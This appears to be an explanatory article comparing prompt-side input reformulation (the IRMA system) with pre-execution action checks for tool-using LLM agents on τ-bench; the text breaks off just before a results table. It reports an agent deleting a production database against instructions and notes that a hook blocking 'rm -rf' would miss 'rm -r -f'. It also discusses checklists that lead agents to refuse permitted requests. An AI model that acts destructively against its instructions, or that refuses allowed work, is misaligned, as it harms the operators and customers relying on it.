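# Input reformulation for LLM agents: adding rules and tool suggestions to the prompt before acting, compared with checking actions afterwards

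## How a tool-using agent works, and where it can be helped

An LLM agent is a large language model that pursues a task by sending messages and calling tools in a loop. A customer-service agent, for instance, talks to a customer, looks up an order or a flight booking, and changes the record if the company's rules allow it. Such agents make mistakes like breaking a rule, picking the wrong tool, or forgetting part of a request. To reduce such mistakes, developers can use input reformulation, which means rewriting or adding to what the agent reads before it chooses its next action. They can also use an action check, in which a second model or a piece of code reviews the agent's proposed tool call before it runs.

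Mishra, Saeidi and colleagues (2025) argued for changing the agent's input in *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy*. Their system, IRMA (Input-Reformulation Multi-Agent), adds the customer's earlier requests and short lists of relevant rules and tools to the agent's prompt. They tested it on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations.

### The agent loop

At each step, the agent reads one long text that begins with the system prompt, the instructions that come before the conversation. In customer service, these include the domain policy, the written rules of the job. Under τ-bench's retail policy, the agent must first confirm the customer's identity, even if the customer provides a user ID. Before making any change to the database, it must list the details and get an explicit "yes". It may make only one tool call at a time, and it may transfer the customer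 to a human only if it can't handle the request itself.

The agent also reads a description of each tool, which gives its name, what it does, and the arguments it takes. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* explains that these descriptions go into the system message and use up part of the model's context, the limited amount of text it can read at once. The agent then reads the conversation so far and the result of every earlier tool call. This text grows with each turn, so the policy, which stays at the top, gets farther from the newest text.

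The agent uses all this to produce either a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request to run a function with particular arguments. Some calls only read data, such as looking up an order, while mutating calls change it, such as cancelling the order or booking a flight. The model only outputs the request. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Usually, the developer's program runs the operation and sends the result back with the rest of the conversation, and the model continues until it produces an ordinary reply. An action check happens between the request and its execution.

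In this arrangement, called function calling, the model writes tool calls in a fixed format that a program can read. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) adds a way of prompting on top of this, in which the model writes free-text "thoughts" between its actions. This enlarges the agent's choices from A, the set of available actions, to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. A thought, such as a plan or a note of what remains to be done, adds to the text that the model reads at the next step but doesn't change the outside world.

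In the original tests, ReAct improved on acting without thoughts, but only slightly on some tasks. With PaLM-540B, a Google model of the time, it scored 27.4% on questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles, against 25.7% for the same model acting without thoughts. Yao and colleagues also saw a characteristic failure in which the model got stuck repeating its previous thoughts and actions. Mishra and colleagues use function calling and ReAct as baselines for IRMA. A ReAct agent already enriches its own input, in a sense, while IRMA uses separate components to do this.

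### Three moments for intervention

Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes how developers can attach hooks to Claude Code, the company's programming agent, at each point where they might step in. A hook is a script, model prompt or similar handler that runs automatically when a given event occurs.

| Moment | Hook in Claude Code | What exists at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent decides | UserPromptSubmit | The user's request, and no proposed action yet |
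| Between proposal and execution | PreToolUse | The exact tool call, which the hook can block |
| After execution | PostToolUse | The call and its consequences |

Anthropic's worked example is a PreToolUse hook that blocks destructive commands. The model proposes a shell command that would delete a folder and its contents. Before running it, Claude Code passes the full command to a short script that searches for the string "rm -rf". If the string is there, the script returns a denial with a reason, and Claude Code blocks the command and shows the model the reason. If not, the command still goes through the ordinary permission procedure.

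After execution, the agent can only repair mistakes, by reading an error message or an unwelcome result and trying something else. Self-reflection, in which a model criticises its own output or past actions and tries again, can also take place at this stage.

The terms used in this field blur the last two moments. Mishra and colleagues describe self-reflection and verification as "post-hoc correction", in contrast to their own method, but in the self-reflection baseline they built, the correction comes before the tool call can change the database. Their pipeline pauses the agent once it has written a tool call. A retriever model picks out the policy rules relevant to the customer's requests, and a verifier model compares the planned call with those rules and writes a justification for its verdict. The call can run only after the agent receives this feedback, so it is an action check by the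 definitions used here. The distinction matters because a completed cancellation may be impossible to reverse, while rejecting a proposed one adds some waiting time.

### Arguments for the input and for the check

A rule that the agent sees early can shape its whole plan. A retail task in τ-bench shows why this matters. A customer called Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair from the same order for the cheapest versions. If she can do only one, she wants whichever saves her more, and she wants to know both amounts. In a transcript from Mishra and colleagues, the agent offers to do both, gets a "yes", and files the return. The exchange then fails with an error, because the return takes the order out of "delivered" status and the policy permits exchanges only on delivered orders.

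The return call broke no rule when the agent made it, because the order had arrived and the customer had agreed. A check of that call alone would have allowed it, although a verifier that also knew about the pending exchange might have stopped it. The mistake was in the plan, and an agent with the exchange rule in its prompt from the start could at least have told Davis that she had to choose.

Reformulating the input also avoids a retry loop. When a check rejects a call, the agent has to produce another one, which then has to be checked. Mishra and colleagues limited their checker to a single round of feedback because it was so slow. But IRMA runs additional models to produce its lists of rules and tools, and this takes time even on turns when the agent would have made no mistake.

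The last argument for early help is that some actions cannot be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a production database despite instructions forbidding it. This is a good reason to intervene before execution, but a poor reason to prefer input reformulation to an action check, because both come before execution. If anything, the case supports the check, because the prohibition was already in the agent's instructions and did not stop it.

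The main advantage of checking an action after the agent proposes it is that the exact call and its arguments are known by then. Rules listed before the agent decides have to be chosen by predicting what it will do. For example, an airline customer wants to fly to San Francisco instead of Los Angeles or, if that isn't possible, to cancel and rebook. The airline does not modify basic economy tickets, and does not cancel them more than 24 hours after booking. Only a lookup reveals that this ticket is basic economy and that the customer bought it 21 hours ago. A list based on the customer's opening message can include both rules, but the agent can't apply them until it has looked up the booking. A check on the proposed cancellation can compare the booking time with the current time.

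A check written in code can also enforce a rule that a model might ignore if it were only in the prompt. Claude Code, for example, does not run a command that a hook has denied. But even though a check examines the exact action, its test can be wrong. It can over-block, which means refusing an action that the policy allows, or it can miss an action it should stop. Anthropic's example hook blocks the deletion of a temporary build folder, which may well be harmless, and would miss the same command with its options written separately as "rm -r -f".

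A developer can use both. The retail system in the Davis task already did so to some extent, since the exchange tool itself rejected the order.

### τ-bench and τ²-bench

In June 2024, Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched τ-bench, a benchmark with 50 airline tasks and 115 retail tasks. A second language model, the user simulator, plays the customer. It follows a written instruction that gives the customer's identity, goal and temperament, and it reveals the details gradually. The agent never sees that instruction and has only the domain policy, the tools and what the customer tells it.

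At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the one that a reference solution produces and searches the agent's messages for any statements that the task requires. The agent scores 1 if both match and 0 otherwise. In the Davis task, the reference solution returns only the water bottle, and the agent must state two figures, 54.04 for the savings from the return and 41.64 for the savings from the exchange. Because the exchange failed, the agent in the printed transcript completed only the return, as the reference solution requires. However, it never stated either figure. It gave the savings on the bed and the chair separately but not their sum, and it did not give the refund for the bottle.

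Scoring a conversation can reveal different faults from reading it. Mishra and colleagues write that an agent that violates any policy rule receives zero reward, but the scoring method doesn't catch every violation. An agent that skipped the compulsory "yes" could still pass if it left the right data behind.

The method also rewards inaction, because on some tasks the correct outcome is an unchanged database, for example when the agent ought to refuse the request. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that outputs all the data it can find passes 40% and 9.6%. An intervention that only makes an agent more reluctant to act could therefore raise its airline score.

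The successor, *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), keeps the airline and retail domains and adds telecom, where the agent helps a customer whose phone is not working properly. The simulated customer has tools of their own, such as one that switches airplane mode on or off. The agent cannot use these tools and has to talk the customer through them. The benchmark has 114 telecom tasks, sampled from 2,285 generated by a program, and success depends on the final state, for instance whether the phone has service. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 succeeded on 74% of retail attempts, 56% of airline attempts and 34% of telecom attempts. When the agent could operate the phone directly, GPT-4.1's telecom score rose by 18 percentage points, which suggests that much of the difficulty lies in guiding another person.

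Checking the agent's tool calls misses many of the decisive steps in this domain, because the customer takes them and the agent contributes only a message. Changes to the input can still help, but more guidance is not always better. Barres and colleagues rewrote the telecom policy as a step-by-step workflow, and performance improved slightly. When they also gave the agent the complete list of correct tool calls, it did worse with the workflow than with the original policy. They suspect that the workflow confused the agent.

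In March 2026 Sierra released another revision, *𝜏³-Bench*, which corrects wrong reference actions and ambiguous tasks in the three existing domains. It reports a score of about 85% for text agents with reasoning. Sierra's *𝜏-voice* identifies the models behind that figure as Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, all much newer than the GPT-4o that Mishra and colleagues used. That leaves less room for an outside aid to help on these tasks.

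A new banking domain is much harder. Airline, retail and telecom each have a single policy file, while in banking the agent must look up the rules in a collection of documents, according to the UK AI Security Institute, which maintains its own version of the benchmark. GPT-5.2, the best model Sierra tested, succeeded on about 25% of the banking tasks. Giving it exactly the documents it needed helped considerably, but raised its success rate only to 40%.

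### Measuring reliability with pass^k

A company deploying an agent needs to know whether the agent fails on the same tasks each time, which an average success rate doesn't show. Suppose one agent always solves four tasks out of five and always fails the other, while a second agent solves each task on four attempts out of five. Both average 80%. The company could route the first agent's hard task to a human, but it can't predict which customers the second agent will fail.

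The measure pass^k, pronounced "pass hat k", separates the two. It is the chance that an agent succeeds at the same task in all of k independent attempts, averaged over tasks. If the agent tries a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimate for that task is

C(c,k) / C(n,k)

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k trials out of n. The formula gives the share of all possible groups of k trials in which every trial succeeded. With 4 successes in 5 trials:

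- pass^1 = 4/5 = 0.8
- pass^2 = C(4,2)/C(5,2) = 6/10 = 0.6
- pass^5 = C(4,5)/C(5,5) = 0/1 = 0, since nobody can choose five successes from four

The first agent above keeps a pass^5 of 0.8, and the second drops to 0. The similarly named pass@k is the chance of at least one success in k attempts, so it rises with k while pass^k falls or stays level.

Mishra and colleagues ran each task five times, so pass^5 is the fraction of tasks that the agent solved every time. A task doesn't count if even one run fails, and each of the 50 airline tasks is worth two percentage points. The do-nothing agent scores 38% at every k because it behaves identically on each attempt.

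Pass^k also mixes consistency with ability, since an agent that fails a task every time is perfectly consistent but scores zero. Rabanser and colleagues therefore use a separate index, (2p − 1)², where p is the success rate on a task. It equals 1 for a task the agent always solves or always fails, and 0.36 for a task it solves four times in five. They found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability across 15 models.

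Some of the inconsistency comes from the simulated customer. Barres and colleagues had annotators read 100 airline conversations in which GPT-4.1 played both agent and customer, and found that in 13% the simulated customer made an error serious enough to prevent success. The rate was 12% in retail and 6% in telecom, where the customer has tools and the simulator has less to make up. At the airline rate, if errors occurred at random, even a flawless agent would succeed in five conversations in a row only about half the time (0.87⁵ ≈ 0.50). That success rate would be higher if the errors were concentrated in a few badly specified tasks.

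## What people learned by reading failures and rewriting prompts by hand

Before building IRMA, Mishra and colleagues had human evaluators read conversations to find where agents went wrong, and then had prompt engineers rewrite the agent's input by hand. In these conversations, GPT-4o played both the agent and the customer on every τ-bench task. The agent ran in two versions, ReAct and function calling, with up to five trials per task.

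### Four causes of failure

The evaluators sorted the failures by cause, because a cause can suggest a remedy. For example, if an agent forgets what the customer asked for, some form of memory might help.

| Cause | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| User instruction hallucination | The simulated customer departs from its script | The customer asks for "cheaper" versions, but the script has "cheapest" |
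| Agent hallucination | The agent's response is wrong or incomplete | The agent leaves out an item or applies a request to the wrong order |
| Domain policy violation | The agent acts against the written rules | The agent tries to exchange items from an order that no longer has "delivered" status |
| Contextual misinterpretation | The agent misunderstands the request and picks the wrong tool | The customer wants to send an item back and get a different one, and the agent files a return instead of an exchange |

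These categories overlap. A policy violation is more a symptom than a cause, and Mishra and colleagues attribute both policy violations and the two kinds of hallucination to models losing track of instructions as a conversation grows. They base this on earlier research about long contexts and did not test it themselves, which they could have done by giving the agent the same request early and late in a conversation.

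They also don't report how many failures had each cause, how many people read the conversations, or how often two readers agreed, so readers can't tell from the classification which remedy would prevent the most failures. Barres and colleagues studied the simulated customers in τ²-bench more systematically. Two annotators reviewed each conversation and judged every customer turn against four criteria.

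Mishra and colleagues identified the tasks where the benchmark was at fault, either because the answer key was wrong or because the simulated customer strayed from its instructions. Judging by their scores before and after removing these tasks, they dropped 19 of the 50 airline tasks, 16 of them for wrong answer keys, and 10 of the 115 retail tasks, 3 of them for wrong answer keys. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for a cleaned set of airline tasks describes similar faults, such as answer keys that require the agent to cancel flights when the policy forbids it. The agent may therefore have been right in some of the airline conversations counted as failures.

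Simulated customers have since become more dependable, at least in banking. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026) introduced the banking tasks in *τ-Knowledge*, with GPT-5.2 as the customer. Their annotators found customer errors serious enough to prevent success in only 4 of 194 conversations. They also made rough estimates of how common each kind of agent failure was by grouping explanations that language models, not people, had written. About 23% of failures involved inefficient searching or unwarranted assumptions, and 14.5% involved products whose terms depended on one another. In another 4%, the agent believed a customer's claim without checking it, for example that the bank had approved a disputed transaction.

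### Retail task 19

Mishra and colleagues use the Mei Davis task, number 19 in the retail set, as their example of a policy violation. The return blocked the exchange because of two separate rules. One changes an order's status to "return requested" after a return, and the other permits exchanges only on "delivered" orders. Neither rule refers to the other, so the agent has to infer that making the return first will rule out the exchange.

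| Proposed call | Order status at the time | Comparison with the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Return the water bottle | Delivered | Allowed, since Davis has agreed and the refund goes to the card she paid with |
| Exchange the pet bed and office chair | Return requested | Refused, since the order must be "delivered" |

A check on the exchange comes too late, because the return has already gone through. Blocking the return would also have been a mistake, because Davis prefers whichever option saves her more, and the bottle's refund of $54.04 is larger than the $41.64 she would save on the bed and the chair ($14.18 + $27.46).

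The evaluators marked the error at the exchange call, but the agent had gone wrong several messages earlier, when it offered Davis both the return and the exchange. The offer was an ordinary message, so an action check would have had no tool call to examine.

The simulated customer also contributed to the failure. Besides asking for "cheaper" versions, it never mentioned that Davis would settle for one of the two requests, and it asked how much she would save from the exchanges but not from the return. Anyone rewriting the agent's input from the conversation alone would not have known her preference, and could at best have prompted the agent to ask about it.

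A rewritten prompt might have helped by placing the return and exchange rules next to Davis's request, though Mishra and colleagues don't report trying one on this task. Both rules were already in the system prompt, so a constraint list would only have made them easier to notice. The agent would still have had to do the harder step of combining them, unless the person rewriting the prompt had done it by adding "she can only have one of these, so ask which".

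Newer models make the same kind of mistake. In one banking task, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit. The bank automatically rejects an increase while a dispute is pending, but many agents carried out the requests in the order the customer made them. Shi and colleagues attribute about 5% of failures to ordering problems like this.

### Rewriting the prompts by hand

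After reading the failures, Mishra and colleagues suspected that in long conversations the agent forgot the customer's first request, lost track of rules in a long policy, and confused tools with similar names, such as "search_direct_flight" and "search_onestep_flight". To test whether better input would help, prompt engineers rewrote the customers' queries and added relevant policy rules and information about tools. The agent then completed the tasks "in most cases". Mishra and colleagues singled out a concise list of rules as especially useful and designed IRMA to produce such lists automatically.

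Mishra and colleagues describe the experiment in only a few sentences of their paper, published in November 2025 in the Findings of EMNLP, a language-processing conference. They don't say how many tasks the engineers tried, how they chose them, how many attempts the agent made with each rewritten prompt, or whether it also retried the same tasks with its original prompt.

That last comparison matters because an agent that fails once often succeeds the next time without any help. The published scores make it possible to estimate how often. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, the chance that it fails and then succeeds is p(1 − p). Averaged over tasks, this equals pass^1 − pass^2. Dividing by the chance of failing the first time gives the share of failed conversations that a simple rerun would fix:

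(pass^1 − pass^2) / (1 − pass^1)

For GPT-4o with function calling, this gives:

- Retail: (0.605 − 0.452) / (1 − 0.605) ≈ 0.39
- Airline: (0.424 − 0.312) / (1 − 0.424) ≈ 0.19

"Most cases" is better than either figure, so if the engineers ran each rewritten prompt once, the rewriting probably helped. If they kept adjusting a prompt until it worked, the result would be much less impressive, because by a similar calculation that includes pass^3, two reruns with the original prompt would produce at least one success for about 55% of failed retail conversations.

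The engineers may also have revealed the answer in their rewritten prompts. Someone who has seen the failed conversation knows which rule the agent overlooked, and someone who has seen the customer's script or the answer key knows even more. An automatic system has none of this information when a new customer writes in. Mishra and colleagues do not report what their engineers had seen. The experiment suggests that GPT-4o could do many of the tasks it had failed, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement a system could reproduce using only the policy and the conversation so far.

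A later experiment on τ²-bench retail tasks tested whether a plan's content matters or whether any extra text would have the same effect. In *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026) gave agents a hand-written plan for each task, listing its subgoals and their order. As a control, the agents also attempted the same tasks with the plan replaced by an equal number of words from the policy, shuffled and put in the same part of the prompt.

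Across four models and 23 tasks, the plans raised the success rate by 7.17 percentage points over the shuffled text, with a 90% interval from 1.15 to 13.36. The shuffled text made little difference compared with no added text. The gain from the plans was 13 points on complicated tasks and 2 points on simpler ones.

The benefit also depended on the model. DeepSeek Flash and Qwen each gained about 13 points, while Kimi lost about 1.5, even though Kimi and Qwen started from nearly the same success rate. Without either DeepSeek Flash or Qwen, the interval for the remaining models includes zero.

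This experiment has the same problem with leaked answers. Someone wrote the plans by hand, and Zhang and colleagues have no record of what that person had seen while writing them. If that person knew the solutions, a gain of seven points is modest.

### How much an ideal input can help

Some researchers deliberately give the agent an ideal input, such as the correct plan or exactly the right documents, and measure how often it still fails. The result is an estimate of the most that automatic reformulation could achieve with the same kind of help.

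Barres and colleagues gave the agent the list of correct tool calls for the telecom tasks in τ²-bench. Under the original policy, both models they tested did better with the list, and OpenAI's o4-mini gained more than GPT-4.1. They take this as a sign that o4-mini was better at using the list.

Current models hardly need such a plan. JT-35B-Flash and GLM-5.2 both score 99.1% on the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *τ²-Bench Telecom Benchmark* page, so improving the input could raise their scores by less than one percentage point.

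There is much more room in banking, where the rules are spread over 698 documents. Shi and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 with three ways of getting at them:

| What GPT-5.2 had to work with | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Every document, placed in the prompt | About 12% |
| Documents it found by searching | Up to 25.5% |
| Exactly the documents the task required | 32.7% |

Choosing the right text matters. GPT-5.2 did worse with the whole collection in its prompt than when it had to search it, which supports the idea behind a short constraint list. But τ-bench's airline and retail policies are far shorter than this collection, so a list has less to filter out.

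Even with exactly the right documents, GPT-5.2 failed two out of three tasks. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, solving 39.7%, up from 24.7% when it had to search for the documents. It solved only 26.8% of the tasks on all four attempts. Missing information probably doesn't explain the remaining failures, because two reviewers who hadn't written the tasks checked that the selected documents were sufficient and worked through each task by hand. An average task requires about 19 documents and more than nine tool calls, and the agent still has to work out how the rules apply. In July 2026, *Learning on the Job* still cited similar scores as the best published results.

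Giving agents an ideal tool shortlist has had mixed results. *MCPVerse* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) contains 250 tasks that agents solve with real tools, such as map services and file editors. Agents received only the tools that human annotators considered necessary for the task in one condition, and more than 220 tools in another. Most models did better with the shortlist. DeepSeek-V3, for example, scored 46.8% with it and 32.2% with the larger set.

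But Claude Sonnet 4 scored about the same either way, at 62.3% and 62.4%, and one version of Qwen3 rose from 44.8% to 53.2% when it had more tools. Lei and colleagues suggest that the larger set let capable models find solutions that the short list had ruled out. If so, a tool shortlist can hold back a capable agent even when every tool on it is relevant. Claude Sonnet 4 still did worse with too many tools, falling to 44.2% when it had more than 550.

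Better input helps most when the agent lacks a fact it cannot work out. In the Davis task, the agent identified the customer by her name and zip code, which is safe in τ-bench because no two of its 500 customers share both. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a τ-bench test with a second customer who had the same name and zip code but was hidden from the agent. In 40 conversations each, Claude Opus 5.5 made 11 changes to the wrong account and GPT-6.1 sol made 7. More reasoning could do little to prevent these errors, because nothing the agents read suggested that a second customer existed. With a complete lookup, neither model changed the wrong account in 40 conversations.

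But the extra information created a privacy problem. In about two in five of the tasks they completed with the full lookup, agents sent the customer a detail that belonged only to the other person.

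## How automatic input reformulation works

IRMA automates what the prompt engineers had done by hand. It expands each customer message before the agent reads it. Mishra and colleagues combine these additions with a system prompt called FACT, which contains instructions for using them.

### The three modules

When a message arrives from the customer, IRMA takes four steps:

1. The memory module adds the message to a stored list of everything the customer has written. This is ordinary code and uses no language model.
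2. The constraint agent, a language model with its own prompt, writes a checklist of the policy rules that bear on the message. If the customer is only answering a question from the main agent, it returns "None".
3. The tool selector, also a language model, lists the tools most likely to be useful and gives a one-line reason for each.
4. IRMA puts each result between a pair of tags, named "memory", "constraints" and "tool_suggested", and passes the whole text to the main agent, which then replies or calls a tool.

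Each module targets one of the three weaknesses that Mishra and colleagues suspected after reading the failures. They also noticed that the agent sometimes dropped the rest of the customer's request after an error or an empty result, and they hoped a fresh list of tools would keep it working on the whole request.

The full policy stays in the system prompt word for word, so reformulation selects rules from it and repeats them close to the newest message. It doesn't add facts, because the two helper models use the customer's words, the policy and the tool descriptions. Neither model queries the database, so they can't check whether an order has arrived.

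In symbols, if P is the policy, T the tool descriptions and u the customer's messages, the added text is

r = f(P, T, u)

The agent already has P, T and u, so r adds no new information about the database. An agent that read its input perfectly and always worked out which rules applied would gain nothing from r. A real agent may benefit because r makes the rules easier to notice, and because another model has already done some of the work of choosing them.

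### FACT, the accompanying system prompt

FACT ("Follow-up question ACTing") changes the instruction part of the agent's system prompt. The change is meant to make the agent ask the customer for missing information before calling a tool. Mishra and colleagues had seen ReAct agents call a tool too early and ask for the information only after getting an error.

The agent must check whether the listed rules are satisfied and ask a follow-up question if anything is missing or unclear. It may call a tool only when all the relevant rules are satisfied, and the tool must be on the suggested list. If the customer gives a placeholder such as "XXX", "[name]" or "123456", the agent must ask for the real value instead of passing the placeholder to a tool. A language model playing the customer might answer "[name]" if its script doesn't include a name, though real people rarely would.

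FACT also covers conflicts between the data and the customer's claims. In the prompt's example, a customer wants a refund for three passengers, but the reservation lists only two. The agent has to point this out and ask whether there is another booking or the customer miscounted. This could prevent a wrong refund, but only if the agent has looked up the reservation and noticed the difference.

Before every action, the agent writes a "Thought" that explains how it used the memory, the rules and the data. IRMA therefore keeps ReAct's free-text thoughts.

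One of FACT's rules forbids the agent from calling tools until it has satisfied all the relevant rules, but the agent has to call a tool to find out whether an order has "delivered" status. A sensible agent will look up the order anyway, but one that takes the rule literally might ask the customer, who could be wrong. Developers could avoid this by applying the rule only to calls that change data, which would exempt lookups.

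Mishra and colleagues also credit FACT with detecting when a simulated customer gives misleading information and handing the conversation to a human, though the prompt doesn't instruct it to do this. A transfer may be sensible in a real company, but in τ-bench it earns no credit if the agent still had a change to make.

Mishra and colleagues found that with FACT alone, the agent could still forget the rules and tools in long conversations, a weakness FACT shares with any long system prompt. They therefore added the modules that repeat the rules and tools.

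### An example of a rewritten message

Mishra and colleagues print the FACT prompt but not a complete rewritten message, so the example below is an illustration. It uses real tool names from τ-bench and shortened versions of its retail rules. Suppose a customer writes:

```
I'm Ana Ruiz, zip code 60614. I'd like to exchange the desk lamp
in my last order for a brighter one, and the T-shirt for a medium.
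```

Without IRMA, this is all that the agent receives as the new message. With IRMA, it might receive this:

```
<memory>
1. I'm Ana Ruiz, zip code 60614. I'd like to exchange the desk lamp
   in my last order for a brighter one, and the T-shirt for a medium.
</memory>

<constraints>
- Identify the customer by email, or by name and zip code.
- Exchange an order only if its status is "delivered". Check first.
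- The exchange tool works only once, so collect every item first.
- Ask which payment method to use for any price difference.
- List the details and get an explicit "yes" before the exchange.
</constraints>

<tool_suggested>
- find_user_id_by_name_zip: finds the customer's account
- get_user_details: lists the customer's orders
- get_order_details: gives the order's status and items
- get_product_details: lists the available lamps and T-shirts
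- exchange_delivered_order_items: exchanges both items in one call
</tool_suggested>
```

The new text is more than four times as long, but all the rules were already in the system prompt. The third rule shows why listing them again might help. In the retail policy, the warning that the exchange tool works only once is among the general remarks about orders, well before the instructions for exchanges. An agent that overlooked it might exchange the lamp and then be unable to exchange the T-shirt.

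Suppose the order has arrived. The agent looks up the available versions, lists the details, and asks Ruiz to confirm. She answers, "Yes, go ahead." The memory now has two messages. The constraint agent should return "None", because she is only answering a question. The tool selector should suggest the exchange tool. It needs more than her latest message, because "Yes, go ahead" doesn't mention an exchange.

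The retail policy requires an explicit "yes" before any change, so the customer's last message before a mutating call will often be that confirmation. In those cases, IRMA doesn't repeat the rules just before the agent makes the change, which is an odd time to omit them. The agent still has the full policy, and if the developer keeps the rewritten messages in the conversation, it also has the checklist from a few messages earlier.

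### What each part can get wrong

The memory module only copies what the customer wrote, so it can't add requests the customer didn't make, but it also copies mistakes. In the Davis conversation, it would have preserved the simulated customer's "cheaper" where the script had "cheapest". If Ruiz later decides to keep the T-shirt, her original request stays in the list, and the agent has to work out that the later message overrides it.

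The constraint agent has a harder job because it must predict which rules will matter before anyone has looked up the order. Suppose Ruiz's order is still "pending". The retail policy then allows the agent to modify the items instead of exchanging them. Modifying items has its own rules, including that the agent can't modify or cancel the order afterwards. But Ruiz asked for an exchange, so the checklist may include only the exchange rules.

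The main agent will discover the problem when it looks up the order. But IRMA rewrites the customer's messages, not tool results, so the lookup doesn't produce a new checklist. If the agent tells Ruiz that the order is pending and asks what she wants to do, her reply answers a follow-up question, so the constraint agent should again return "None", and the rules for pending orders might never appear in the checklist.

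The agent could still find the missing rules in the system prompt, but FACT describes the checklist as the "required policy conditions", which may lead the agent to treat it as complete. An omission is particularly risky in the airline tasks. According to the policy, the booking system doesn't check the rules on changing flights or cancelling reservations, so the agent must. For example, if the checklist leaves out the rule against cancelling a trip that the passenger has already partly flown, and the agent forgets it, the booking system won't stop the cancellation.

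An irrelevant rule can cause the opposite mistake, a refusal of something that the policy allows. Suppose an airline customer with a basic economy ticket wants to move to business class on the same flights. Under the policy, basic economy flights "cannot be modified", but all customers can change cabin, including those in basic economy. A checklist with only the first rule could lead the agent to refuse. FACT makes this more likely, because the agent is not allowed to call a tool until it has satisfied the rules it considers relevant.

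The constraint agent can also change a rule's meaning by shortening it. In retail, a refund may go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card. If the checklist mentions only the original payment method, the agent reading it may refuse a customer who wants the money on a gift card. A developer could reduce this risk by having the constraint agent select numbered rules from the policy and using code to copy them exactly, though this would make the checklist longer.

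A missing tool can be more serious than a missing rule because FACT restricts the agent to the listed tools: "You must only choose from this list". If Ruiz's order is pending, the agent needs the tool for modifying pending orders, but a list based on the word "exchange" might include only the exchange tool, which works only for delivered orders. The agent then has to disobey the instruction or give up on a request it could have completed. The same problem arises if a request is outside the agent's powers and the list leaves out the tool for transferring the customer to a human. Telling the agent to try the listed tools first would keep most of the benefit of a short list and let the agent recover from a bad one.

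### Counting the model calls

Mishra and colleagues call IRMA "loop-free" because it doesn't reject actions and try again. They also describe it as more cost-effective than the alternatives, but they don't report the number of model calls, the amount of text processed, or the cost in dollars. The number of calls can be estimated from the design.

Suppose the agent replies to six customer messages and makes ten tool calls, three of them mutating. The table shows how many model calls each kind of help adds, assuming that IRMA runs both helpers for every customer message and the checkers approve every action. The last column shows the same count for the Davis conversation, in which the agent replied to four messages and made seven tool calls, two of them mutating.

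| Kind of help | Extra model calls | Six-message example | Davis conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRMA | Two per customer message | 12 | 8 |
| One model checks mutating calls | One per mutating call | 3 | 2 |
| Two models check mutating calls | Two per mutating call | 6 | 4 |
| Two models check every tool call | Two per tool call | 20 | 14 |
| Code checks the calls | None | 0 | 0 |

When the constraint agent returns "None", the acting agent's input is shorter, but the system still needs a model call to determine that no list is necessary.

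For comparison, Mishra and colleagues built a self-reflection system that checks every tool call with two models, a retriever and a verifier. IRMA needs fewer model calls, but much of the difference comes from the self-reflection system checking lookups, which can't damage the database. If the retriever and verifier checked only tool calls that change the database, they would add half as many model calls as IRMA in both conversations.

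Rejections make checking more expensive. If the checker rejects a call, the agent has to propose another, which adds one model call. If the two models then check the new proposal, the rejection adds three calls in total. With r rejections, the six-message example would need

6 + 3r

extra calls, which equals IRMA's 12 when r is 2. With more than two rejections, IRMA is cheaper. Mishra and colleagues allowed only one round of feedback and didn't check the second proposal, so under their limit a check on the three mutating calls would add at most nine calls.

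If no tool calls are rejected, IRMA needs fewer model calls than a two-model check whenever there are fewer customer messages than checked tool calls. For example, a programming agent may run dozens of commands after a single instruction. IRMA would add only two model calls, while checking every command would add two per command. With IRMA, however, the agent would do the whole task with rules and tools chosen before its first command. In a long conversation with many questions and only one change to an order, a check on mutating calls would add far fewer model calls than IRMA.

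Using one model instead of two also reduces the number of calls. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) runs a single verifier before the agent responds to each customer message, and again if the agent attempts a change before meeting the conditions for it. In the six-message example, this would add six calls plus one for each intercepted attempt. The verifier reads the policy, the tool descriptions, a map of the required steps and the conversation, so each call involves a lot of text. Kang and colleagues put the cost at about $0.40 per conversation.

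The customer's wait depends on whether the model calls can run at the same time, as well as on how many there are. IRMA's two helpers don't need each other's results, so a developer could run them in parallel, and the customer would wait only for the slower one. The retriever and verifier have to run one after the other, because the verifier needs the rules that the retriever finds. If IRMA's helpers ran in parallel and every model call took equally long, IRMA and a two-model check on mutating calls would add about the same total delay in the six-message example. IRMA would spread the delay over all six replies, while the check would add it only when the agent was about to change something.

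Better input might also shorten the conversation and save some of the agent's own calls. Mishra and colleagues compared the number of turns in conversations where the agent succeeded:

| Method | Airline turns | Retail turns |
|---|---|---|
| IRMA | 14.6 | 23.5 |
| Function calling | 15.7 | 26.6 |
| ReAct | 17.9 | 23.4 |
| Self-reflection | 20.3 | 31.4 |

IRMA used 1.1 fewer turns than function calling in airline conversations and 3.1 fewer in retail. Even if each of those turns had required a model call, the reduction would not offset two helper calls per customer message in a conversation with more than one message. Compared with self-reflection, IRMA used 5.7 fewer turns in airline and 7.9 fewer in retail, although the paper's text gives the airline figure as 8.3. These comparisons include only successful conversations, and each method succeeded on a different set of tasks, so a method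 that solved more of the long tasks would appear slower.

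## What the benchmark results and ablations show

Mishra and colleagues ran IRMA on all 50 airline tasks and all 115 retail tasks in τ-bench, five times each. They compared it with function calling, ReAct, and a self-reflection pipeline that checks each planned tool call. Every agent and helper used GPT-4o. IRMA solved more tasks five times out of five than any other method did, but its average success rate was about the same as function calling's.

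### Scores on the full set of tasks

The numbers in brackets are the tasks that each agent solved five times out of five.

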